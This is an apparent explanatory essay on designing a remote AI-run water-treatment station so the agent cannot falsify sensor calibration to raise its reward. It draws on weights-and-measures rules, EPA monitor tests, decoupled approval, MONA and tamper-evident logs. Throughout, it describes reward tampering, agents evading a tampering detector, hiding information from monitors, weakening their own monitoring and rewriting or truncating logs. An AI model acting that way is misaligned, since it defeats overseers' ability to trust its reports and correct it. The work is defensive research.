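Larger adjustments to a scale have to leave a trace. NCWM's rules depend on how someone can reach the settings:

| Access to the settings | Required protection |
|---|---|
| Only at the scale | A physical seal, or two event counters |
| Remote, but only after someone enables it with hardware at the scale | A seal on that hardware, or two event counters |
| Remote, with no restriction or only a software lock such as a password | An event logger |

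One of the two counters counts calibration changes and the other counts configuration changes. For each change, an event logger stores a number from 000 to 999, the setting that changed, its new value, and the date and time. It must have room for ten records per protected setting, but need not hold more than 1,000 in total. The *General Code* also requires this protection for updates to the software that determines measurements.

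The station's agent changes its settings through software, so it belongs in the last row. With two settings, the offset and the gain, a logger of the minimum size would hold 20 records. If the agent corrected both every month, the log would cover only the last ten months. A logger with 1,000 records would cover more than 41 years. If the counter returns to 000 after 999, exactly 1,000 changes would leave it showing the same number as before.

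Short records are enough when inspectors visit regularly. At the station, the first inspector may not arrive for 30 years. Even a cryptographic log that the agent can't rewrite would not stop a false correction before then.

### Scaling up monitors that read low

Under the US Acid Rain Program, a power plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits in a year. Companies can buy and sell allowances, so a monitor that reads low saves its owner money. Part 75 of the federal air rules requires owners to test these monitors routinely with gases of known concentration. According to the copy of the rules published by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm, owners must also explain in writing how they will adjust each component.

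*Sources of Bias in the Data Acquisition and Handling System* (2015), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), warns that automated corrections of "zero" and "span" (roughly, offset and gain) can be unwarranted and introduce errors. It advises owners to forbid them, or else to have the vendor define each adjustment precisely and print it out.

Routine tests cannot catch every error, so Part 75 also requires periodic comparisons with an independent method. EPA's *Overview* (2015) describes how this works. Testers measure the gas in the stack at least nine times while the monitor is running, and subtract the monitor's reading from the reference value each time. From the average difference d̄ and the standard deviation S of the differences, they calculate a margin for chance:

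margin = t × S / √n

where n is the number of runs and t is 2.306 for nine runs. The monitor then has to pass two tests:

- For sulphur dioxide, the size of d̄ plus the margin must not exceed 10 per cent of the average reference value.
- d̄ must not be larger than the margin. If it is, the monitor reads too low for chance to be a likely explanation.

EPA added the second test because a monitor that always read 9 per cent low could pass the first. An owner whose monitor fails the second test must either remove the cause or multiply all later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

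factor = 1 + |d̄| / average monitor reading

Suppose the reference method averages 100 parts per million (ppm) over nine runs, the monitor averages 96, and S is 3 ppm. The margin is 2.306 × 3/3, or about 2.3 ppm. The monitor passes the accuracy test because the 4 ppm difference plus the margin is only 6.3 per cent of the reference average, but it fails the bias test because the difference is larger than the margin. The factor is 1 + 4/96, or about 1.042. If the monitor later records 9,600 tons of sulphur dioxide, the owner needs 10,000 allowances. EPA says factors typically add 3 to 4 per cent.

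Some bias still goes uncorrected, and the amount can be larger when the runs scatter widely, because scatter increases the margin. The accuracy test limits uncorrected bias to 5 per cent, since d̄ is then no larger than the margin and the two together can be at most 10 per cent. Testers may also make extra runs and reject up to three, provided nine remain. If the differences are normally distributed and a tester makes 12 runs and drops the three in which the monitor looks lowest, d̄ falls by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. In the example it would fall from 4 to about 2.8 ppm, cutting the correction by nearly a third. The agent at the station should therefore not choose which comparisons to reject.

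### Why correcting in one direction is enough

EPA's rule never scales a reading down. A monitor that reads high is allowed if it passes the accuracy test, because its error makes the owner use more allowances. Environment Canada requires owners to correct bias in either direction. The table shows how many allowances a plant that emits 10,000 tons would need under each approach, assuming the tests detect and measure the bias exactly.

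| Monitor's error | No correction | Upward correction only | Correction both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent low | 9,600 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 per cent high | 10,400 | 10,400 | 10,000 |

Without correction, the owner saves 400 allowances by letting the monitor read low. Correcting low readings upward removes that saving, but the owner still bears the cost when the monitor reads high and so has a financial reason to find and repair that error.

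Correcting both ways also removes the saving, but it gives owners a reason to tamper with the comparison. An owner who could make the reference method read 4 per cent low would get a factor of 0.96 for an accurate monitor, and pay for 9,600 tons. With upward correction only, the same tampering could hide a monitor that reads low, but could never push reported emissions below the monitor's reading.

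Neither approach recovers past savings if the correction applies only to later readings, as EPA's does. If a monitor starts reading low the day after a test, its owner saves allowances until the next test. The station's software could estimate how much extra reward the agent had received since the last comparison and deduct it, but the agent would then have more to gain from falsifying the comparison.

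### Limits on size, total and direction at the station

Suppose the station's software accepts one correction a month and limits each to 0.02 mg/L. Honest correction needs only about 0.008 a month, so the limit leaves some room for noise. But the agent can use the full 0.02 every time. After 30 years it has stored an offset of 7.2 when the true value is 3. In general, if the limit is δ and the sensor drifts by d between corrections, the stored offset can exceed the true one after n corrections by

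n × (δ − d)

which grows without bound as long as δ is larger than d. The limit also fails quickly if the software doesn't restrict how often the agent can make corrections. At one a day, the agent could hide all 4 mg/L of pollution in about 200 days.

A limit on the size of corrections can also obstruct an honest agent. If a coating suddenly adds 1 mg/L to the sensor's offset, correcting for ordinary drift leaves the agent only about 0.012 mg/L a month for the new error, so it needs seven years to catch up.

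Limiting the cumulative total puts a firm bound on the error. Under Handbook 44, for example, a scale that sets its zero when switched on may normally cancel no more than 20 per cent of its capacity. If the station's software allows a total of 2 mg/L, the agent can never store 7. However, the true offset reaches 2 in year 20, after which the software blocks honest corrections. By year 30 the estimate is 5 mg/L instead of 4, and the agent's reward is 5 a day instead of 6. A higher limit delays this, but gives the agent more room to cheat in the early years.

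Designers also have to decide what happens when the agent reaches the total. The US rules for machines that test car exhaust, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require an automatic zero and span check before every test. If the drift exceeds the machine's range of adjustment, the machine locks and can't run the test. A garage can call a technician, but a locked sensor at the station would leave the agent treating water it couldn't measure. If the agent also received no reward while the sensor was locked, it would have a reason to hide drift as it approached the limit. Switching to a spare sensor would be better than locking the only one.

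Whether a limit on the direction of corrections works depends on which way the sensor drifts. Suppose the designers copy EPA and accept only corrections that raise the estimated pollution. The agent can't gain from such a correction, but fouling at the station makes the sensor read too high, so the software would reject every honest correction and leave the sensor uncalibrated. The power plant's owner can repair a monitor that reads high, but the station's agent can only correct the readings, which the rule forbids. Accepting only corrections that lower the estimate would allow all the honest corrections, but also all the false ones that benefit the agent.

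Handbook 44 also limits the direction of tare corrections. A scale's tare mechanism subtracts the weight of the container from the total, and it may only lower the displayed weight. This protects customers who buy by weight, but not someone selling copper to a scrap dealer.

Designers could make a direction limit useful by choosing a sensor that reads lower as it fouls. Honest corrections would then lower the agent's reward, so the software could refuse any correction that raised it. Corrections would have to follow a fixed schedule so that the agent couldn't neglect them. Cleaning the sensor would require an exception, because the offset would then have to go back up.

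Noise is also a problem for one-way corrections. Suppose a sensor doesn't drift at all, and the software compares it with a reference every month with a random error of 0.05 mg/L. If the software accepts only results that lower the stored offset, the offset always reflects the lowest error so far. After 360 comparisons, it is about 0.15 mg/L too low on average. EPA largely avoids this by correcting only a bias that chance is unlikely to explain, and by replacing the old correction factor after each new comparison.

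### Limits tied to a drift model

A limit that grows with the expected drift avoids the worst faults of a fixed total. For the earlier fouling range of 0.05 to 0.15 mg/L a year, the software can require the stored offset after t years to be between 0.05t and 0.15t mg/L. The agent can then correct for any drift in that range, but it can't store an offset of 3 mg/L in the first year. If the true drift is 0.1 mg/L a year, the stored offset can be too high by at most 0.05t mg/L.

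The next table compares this with the limits on correction size and total correction. It includes only excess offset that increases the agent's reward, which can't exceed 4 mg/L because the estimate reaches zero at that point.

| Limit | Largest excess after 1 year (mg/L) | Largest excess after 30 years (mg/L) | Effect on honest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | None |
| 0.02 mg/L per monthly correction | 0.14 | 4 | Slow to correct sudden changes |
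| 2 mg/L in total | 1.9 | None; the offset is at least 1 too low | Blocked after year 20 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 mg/L a year | 0.05 | 1.5 | Blocked if the true offset leaves the range |

An excess of 1.5 mg/L is still a large error. A protected reference sensor can reduce it by resetting the range of allowed offsets. Suppose a comparison every five years measures the offset to within 0.05 mg/L, and the range then widens from that result by 0.05 mg/L a year. The stored offset can then be too high by at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.05, or 0.3 mg/L, no matter how long the station operates.

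The model can also be wrong about a particular sensor. If a coating adds 1 mg/L in year 12, the true offset becomes 2.2 mg/L, above the upper limit of 1.8. With no new comparison, the limit doesn't catch up with the true offset until year 20. Raising the limit whenever the agent reports a coating would make the limit useless, since the agent could invent one. The *General Code* has a better rule, which forbids owners from using an adjustment to compensate for defective or badly worn parts and requires them to repair or replace the parts first. A similar rule could require the station's agent to clean the sensor or switch to a spare when a correction falls outside the range.

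If cleaning returns the true offset to zero in year 12, the lower limit still requires a stored offset of at least 0.6, so even an honest agent receives 0.6 a day too much. Designers could restart the range after a reference comparison confirms the cleaning. They could also follow EPA and limit only corrections that increase the agent's reward, as long as the agent can't benefit from a low offset in some other way, such as by triggering a separate pump.

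All these limits work only if the agent can't change them. A grocer can't rewrite Handbook 44, but an agent with full access to the station's software could raise a limit from 0.02 to 2 as easily as it could store a false offset.

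## Taking calibration out of the planner's hands

Designers can keep an agent from rewriting the limits on its sensor corrections by splitting it into two parts. At the station, the planner would still choose chemicals and run pumps to raise its reward. A separate calibrator in the same machine would decide every correction and gain nothing from the reward.

With this division, the hardware can block every attempt by the planner to write to the stored offset. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that tampering, even accidental tampering, is hard to avoid when an agent's feedback depends on things it must handle to do its task. The agent must handle the offset only if it does its own calibrating. If another component does it, the planner has no legitimate reason to write to that memory.

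### What each part may read and write

| | Planner | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings | Reads | Reads |
| Reference sensor, blanks and test doses | No access | Starts the tests and reads the results |
| Clock, thermometer and exposure counter | Reads | Reads |
| Reward and plans | Reads | No access |
| Stored offset and gain | Reads | Reads and writes |
| Limits on corrections | Reads | Reads |

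Kumar and colleagues use a similar rule in REALab, their simulated environment for studying tampering. Designers can add meters that measure the simulation's true state, but only the component that supplies feedback can read them.

Hiding the reward from the calibrator offers limited protection, because the calibrator has access to the estimated pollution and could work out the reward from it. It matters more that nothing in the calibrator's design or training favours a high reward. Designers can train it before launch on sensors in test tanks, where they know the true offset b, and penalise each stored offset c by (c − b)². The calibrator then minimises its average penalty by storing the expected offset given the evidence, and the penalty for an error of a given size is the same in either direction.

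The planner must be physically unable to write calibration data, for example because the memory chip's write line runs only to the calibrator. Instructions alone are weaker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

The planner may still notice a problem first, such as a jump in the readings after it changes a pump, so it should be able to request a test. But its requests can bias the result. Suppose the planner knows the true offset well from earlier calibrations and asks for a second run whenever the first comes out too low. If the calibrator averages the two, and each run has a random error of 0.05 mg/L, the stored offset is about 0.01 mg/L too high on average. The calibrator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs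 before it starts. A quota of two requests a year would limit what the planner gains by asking for a fresh calibration when the last one was unfavourable. The planner should not be able to cancel a test, choose the reference or propose a value.

Messages from the calibrator to the planner, such as a report that the sensor needs cleaning, are less risky than messages the other way. *DeepInnovator* (2026) describes a similar split in training an AI research agent, where one model comments on the agent's drafts and another scores them. The agent can't raise its score by echoing the comments, because the commenting model plays no part in scoring, but the agent could still learn to exploit the scoring model.

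### Fixed code, a learned module or a second agent

Fixed code can do most routine calibration. If the calibrator makes five comparisons and an air bubble lowers one result by 2 mg/L, the mean falls by 0.4 mg/L. The median, or middle value, falls by only about 0.015 mg/L on average if the random error is 0.05 mg/L. Code that uses the median therefore doesn't need to decide which comparison to discard, so the planner has no such decision to influence. Designers can also test the code on thousands of simulated faults before launch, but it may mishandle faults they didn't anticipate.

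A learned module could recognise more kinds of fault, for example by distinguishing the slow curve of fouling from the sudden step of a chemical coating. However, a planner that keeps learning may find inputs that the module misreads. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar case in a model trained to predict what a computer would display after a command. A learned judge scored the predictions, and the model began inserting remarks that the operation had completed successfully, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers countered this by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check that such remarks could not affect.

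A second AI agent could investigate a new fault and devise a test for it, but it could also work out what the planner wants, misunderstand its own task or accept a bad argument.

| Calibrator | Unforeseen faults | Main way for the planner to influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Handles them badly | Changing the physical conditions of a test |
| Learned module | Handles those that resemble its training data | Finding inputs it misreads |
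| Second AI agent | May diagnose them | Both of these, and persuasion |

Fixed code is the best default for a station that nobody can visit. A learned module or second agent could still request extra tests or recommend switching to a spare sensor, as long as only the fixed code can write the offset.

### Decoupled approval

The main experiment on separating an agent's feedback from its actions is in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied how an agent can learn the intended task when it can influence every source of feedback. Their agents learned from approval, a score for how good an action is that accounts for its later consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the agent only has to maximise its next approval score.

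An agent that receives approval for the action it has just taken can still profit from tampering, since that action may corrupt its own score. Asking a supervisor before each action would solve this, but the supervisor would have to answer every question before the agent could move. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait:

1. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π: an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
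2. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. It receives a possibly corrupted approval score d for k.
4. It changes its policy parameters θ by α d ∇ log π(k | s), where α sets the size of the step. A higher score makes k more likely in future.

In the ordinary version, k and a are the same action.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds an amount that depends on the new state but not on the question:

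d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

Here δ is the true approval and c(s′) the corruption. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the expected policy change splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns as if its feedback were uncorrupted.

In one of their small examples, an honest action has a true approval of 1, and a corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. An ordinary agent receives 1 for honesty and 10 for corruption. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to the score for whichever action the agent asks about, so the agent receives an average of 6 for honesty and 5 for corruption.

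A false sensor offset fits the assumption fairly well. If the station's agent stores an offset of 7 instead of 3, any score computed from the estimated pollution rises by 4, whichever action the agent asked about. The assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. For example, an agent could edit its supervisor's records so that "store 7" received top marks. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method can still work if such actions are rare enough during training.

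### The results in REALab

REALab has no secure channel for feedback. It stores each score as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional room, and the agent can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next score, while moving the other falsifies all later ones.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

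| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of a good policy, secure feedback | 8% | 14.0 |
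| Standard, secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row learned from the true rewards and had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidental bumps. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that.

Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement. Learning from approval and looking only one step ahead had already cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent, because the agent no longer crossed the room to reach the blocks. It still picked them up when they lay near its path to the apples, and decoupling prevented most of these pickups. A sensor that the agent uses every day is always close by, so decoupling should matter more at the station than it did in this room.

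The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with secure access to the true rewards. The station would need an equally good source of approval scores, built before launch. A sensor can't provide them because it measures what the last dose did to the water, not what another dose would have done. The results are also averages of only two training runs per agent, except for standard reinforcement learning, which had three runs and a tampering rate that varied by 20 per cent across them.

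Training a planner against its calibrator's alarms may teach it to tamper without setting them off. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had never trained against it. They then subtracted the detector's estimated probability of tampering from a new agent's reward and ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded one half. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector.

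### Approval and judgement since 2025

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind group, extends the idea of short-sighted learning from approval. The method trains an agent to maximise only the sum of its immediate reward and a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test, a grid world, the episode ends once a camera sees a box fall into a hole. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box for extra reward, while the short-sighted agent did not.

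The method works against plans that take several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't prevent single bad actions that are rewarded immediately. It therefore complements a separate calibrator. The write ban stops the agent from storing a false offset, which takes only one step. Coating the sensor before a test and wiping it afterwards takes several steps, and a short-sighted planner has no reason to begin because the coating lowers the reward at first.

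Farquhar and colleagues also found that this protection can fail. In one task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. They based approval of the summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the hints. A calibrator that judged its corrections by how well the station seemed to perform afterwards would have the same flaw.

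Replacing the ideal supervisor with a learned one has proved difficult. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the original data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of camera episodes and ideal approval led to none. With his best learned supervisor, the agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. Heath warns that an agent can avoid cheating by failing at everything. His runs were several hundred times shorter than the originals, and most used a single random seed.

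Research on AI judges suggests a further rule for calibrators that are AI models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 per cent. Three judges from different model families still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve each one.

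Telling the judge to recompute each answer hardly helped, and the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, the rate fell to 1.2 per cent. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse. An AI calibrator should likewise commit to an offset before it sees the planner's estimate.

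### Conditions the planner controls

Even if the planner can't edit the calibrator, the calibrator has to test sensors in a station the planner runs. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model that wrote the tests for its own program learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The planner can similarly make a sensor's test too easy by choosing the water the sensor is tested in.

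Suppose the sensor's gain has fallen to 0.9, so that it reads 3 + 0.9x, and the calibrator corrects only the offset, by comparing the sensor with a clean twin. At the usual 4 mg/L, the sensor reads 6.6, the calibrator stores an offset of 2.6, and the estimate is correct. But if the planner treats the water heavily before each comparison and lowers the concentration to 1 mg/L, the sensor reads 3.9 and the calibrator stores 2.9. When the concentration returns to 4 mg/L, the estimate is 3.7, and the planner gains 0.3 a day without falsifying any reading in the comparison.

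It is also not clear that the planner has done anything wrong, since cleaning the water is its job. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to maintain the conditions that feedback needs.

The calibrator could avoid the problem in this example if it had its own sealed chamber, where it could test the sensor in pure water and with a known dose. Those tests would reveal both the offset of 3 and the gain of 0.9. The calibrator would also need its own valves, heater and power supply, or the planner could stop it from running tests. The chamber tests would still miss some errors that appear only in the station's own water, and the planner decides what that water contains.

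### Training that reaches both parts

If designers train the whole station to maximise reward, the calibrator will learn to tamper in the planner's place. A higher stored offset brings more reward, so each training step that updates the calibrator pushes the offset up.

Selection can have the same effect without any such step. Suppose designers build 20 stations whose calibrators differ only by chance, with a typical bias of 0.05 mg/L in either direction. If they keep the station with the highest observed reward, its calibrator will store an offset about 0.09 mg/L too high on average.

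Uesato and colleagues found a subtler link between the agent's actions and its questions in the Q-learning version of their method. The agent chose the two independently at each step, but from the same policy, which changed during training. In periods when the agent tampered more, it also asked about tampering more, so those questions coincided with inflated scores. To correct for this, they gave rarely asked questions more weight. In 100 runs of their small example, the corrected agent preferred the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs for the uncorrected agent.

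Before launch, designers can solve this problem completely by training and selecting the calibrator solely on its errors in test tanks, blocking any influence from the reward, and then freezing the calibrator.

The reply is weaker if the calibrator keeps learning at the station, because the planner influences the data it learns from. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related failure in training from human feedback, where a reward model can come to favour an unwanted behaviour because it tends to accompany good answers. This can happen without anyone poisoning the data, and without the model detecting that it is being trained. Freezing the calibrator avoids the problem, but then it can't learn about kinds of drift that its designers never saw.

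### Two copies of one model

Designers might save effort by using one AI model as both planner and calibrator. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models rate their own actions. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in its input.

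In a coding test, a model rating programs in a new conversation gave a randomly chosen correct program a higher rating than a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 89 per cent when the model rated its program in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. Running the calibrator in a separate context, with no access to the planner's conversation, is therefore a good way to address this problem.

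Zhou's remedy assumes that the judge and the answerer err largely independently. That was plausible in his experiment because he had stopped the answering model from reasoning at length, while the judge solved 93 per cent of the problems. But the two copies at the station could make the same mistake. If both believe that fouling adds 0.2 mg/L a year when it adds 0.1, committing to an answer first won't expose the error.

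Models from different companies are less independent than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is roughly

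n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives only 1.4 for these three. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence: a panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent of the three strong models.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models tended to err on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that shared errors inflate the judged model's score, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest when the judge and the judged model came from the same company or family.

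A physical reference addresses the problem of shared mistakes better than any choice of AI models, which can't fully solve it. A sensor in pure water reads 3 regardless of the two models' assumptions about fouling.

### Faults in a sealed calibrator

The barrier that stops the planner from tampering with the calibration also stops it from repairing it. Suppose a damaged memory cell adds 1 to every offset the calibrator stores. The planner can't fix the cell, and it has no reason to report the fault, because the fault has raised its reward by 1 a day.

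Redundancy is a good reply to random damage. If each calibrator has a 10 per cent chance of failing within 30 years, and failures are independent, then two or more out of three fail with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote among three calibrators would reduce the risk from 10 to about 3 per cent. The circuit that counts the votes must be equally reliable. The planner must not be able to switch calibrators off, or it could keep only the one that stores the highest offset.

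Design errors have no comparable remedy. Three copies of the same faulty code produce the same wrong offsets, and three programs written by different teams may still share a wrong assumption about how sensors age. If the planner could replace the code, it could also install a false offset. The calibrator can at least record its raw comparisons along with its corrections, so that the first people to reach the station can recalculate the offsets and find the error.

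## Calibration logs and what a late audit can establish

The first people to reach the station can recalculate its offsets only if the records still contain what the calibrator originally wrote. They can't confirm this from an ordinary log file. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents keep a simple text log that malicious tools can overwrite. An agent that stored a false offset in year 2 could replace the entry with an innocent-looking one in year 29, and the auditors would see nothing wrong. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, although it can't prevent it.

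### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, the logger calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

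Here Dⱼ is the data in entry j, H is the hash function and Yⱼ is the new hash. Yⱼ therefore depends on every entry so far. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Suppose the station writes one entry a year. The correct offsets for the first three years are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 mg/L, but in year 2 the agent stores 0.60 and gains 0.4 reward a day. In hundredths of a mg/L, the log entries are 10, 60 and 30. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that adds the entry to the previous hash, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0.

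| Entry | Original offset | Original hash | Offset after the cover-up | Hash it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 675 | 20 | 442 |
| 3 | 30 | 519 | 30 | 453 |

If the agent changes 60 to 20 and nothing else, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 442 instead of the logged 675. If the agent also changes 675 to 442, the third hash no longer matches, because hashing 442 with 30 gives 453 and the log has 519. But if the agent changes 519 to 453 too, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who wrote down 519 beforehand can tell that the log was altered.

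### Keys that the logger destroys

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how to protect old entries without an outside copy of the hash. The logger and the designers start with the same secret key, A₁. Leaving out the encryption that keeps entries private, the logger does three things for each entry:

1. It calculates the chain hash Yⱼ.
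2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to calculate a seal, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a number that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys the old key.

An agent that breaks into the logger after the third entry finds only A₄. It can't run the hash function backwards to recover A₂ or A₃, so it can't make new seals for the second and third entries. The designers still have A₁ and can calculate every later key from it. If the agent breaks in just before the logger destroys A₃, it can rewrite the third entry but not the first two.

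This property is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001) defined it precisely in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* and proved that standard methods can provide it when a generator keeps producing new keys in this one-way fashion.

An auditor has to check every seal. Suppose the agent breaks in after the third entry, changes the 60 to 20 and recalculates the chain. It can't repair the second and third seals, but it has A₄, so it can validly seal the fourth entry of the altered chain. An auditor who checks only the newest seal would accept the log. Ma and Tsudik pointed out this weakness in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* in 2008. A monthly log has 360 seals after 30 years, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

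The scheme assumes that the logger was trustworthy for some period before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control. The agent is at the station from the first day, so if it kept the log itself, it could copy A₁ before the first entry and later rewrite all 30 years of entries. The keys therefore have to be kept, like the stored offset, in sealed hardware that belongs to the calibrator.

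### Deleting the newest entries

A chain of log entries remains valid when entries are deleted from its end. If the agent deletes the last 20 of 360 entries, all the hashes and seals of the first 340 remain correct. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. It is useful to an intruder because the newest entries describe the break-in.

They note that a trusted machine could detect the loss if it knew how many entries to expect, which would require logging at a fixed rate. They consider this wasteful for ordinary computers, where events come irregularly, but calibration can follow a fixed schedule. A station that calibrates on the first of every month should have 360 entries after 30 years, so an auditor can count them to see whether any are missing. If entries 341 to 360 are missing, the agent cannot replace them, because the logger has destroyed their keys.

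The count doesn't cover irregular events, such as an extra calibration that the planner requested. For these, Ma and Tsudik have the logger fold each new seal into one running seal for the whole log. To remove later entries undetected, the agent would need the running seal from the last entry it keeps, but the logger has already overwritten that seal. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a faster system that combines seals similarly. *CVM-Store* (2026) uses a trusted counter instead. Each entry contains its own number and the previous entry's, and the system separately protects the first and last numbers, so an auditor can detect if entries are cut from either end.

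The agent's remaining option is to make the deletion look like an accident. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, study intruders who alter a log and then crash the machine, which leaves the same traces as an ordinary crash. An insider who watches the log grow can also try to restore the system to an earlier state. The paper's defence uses two keys that change at different rates. Real power cuts are likely at a station that runs for 30 years, so auditors will probably find some damage even if the agent is honest.

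### Witnesses outside the log

Counters and running seals depend on protected memory inside the station. A record kept elsewhere gives stronger evidence. The simplest is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a log with fewer entries than its checkpoint records fails verification, but entries written after the last checkpoint have no such protection. If the station sent a checkpoint by radio once a year, at most 12 monthly entries would be unprotected. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 30 years of these annual hashes would take less than a kilobyte.

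Two stations could also record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, a method Schneier and Kelsey describe. An agent that wanted to rewrite its own log would then have to alter the other station's log as well. This works less well if both stations run copies of the same agent.

If the radio link is slow, auditors can't download the whole log to check one entry. A hash chain makes this worse, because proving that an entry belongs to it requires all the hashes between that entry and the latest one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, but checking one entry requires only one neighbouring hash from each level. In a log of 80 million entries, a proof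 took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain.

A station that records one sensor reading a minute would have about 15.8 million readings after 30 years. A Merkle tree of that size has 24 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the station could prove that any one reading is in the tree with a 768-byte proof. The station could also give a short proof that this year's tree contains all of last year's readings unchanged.

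Crosby and Wallach designed the tree for a logger that nobody trusts at any time, which is closer to the station's situation than an honest logger that someone later breaks into. But their guarantee depends on auditors receiving the roots as the log grows. If the logger knows that nobody will ever check a root, it can falsify whatever that root covers. The station has no contact for 30 years, so a tree protects the auditors no better than a plain chain.

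### Intact logs with false entries

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain and trees with a public blockchain, which stores the tree roots where no operator can change them. In tests on simulated workloads, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it happens. Neither delay would matter for a station that calibrates once a month.

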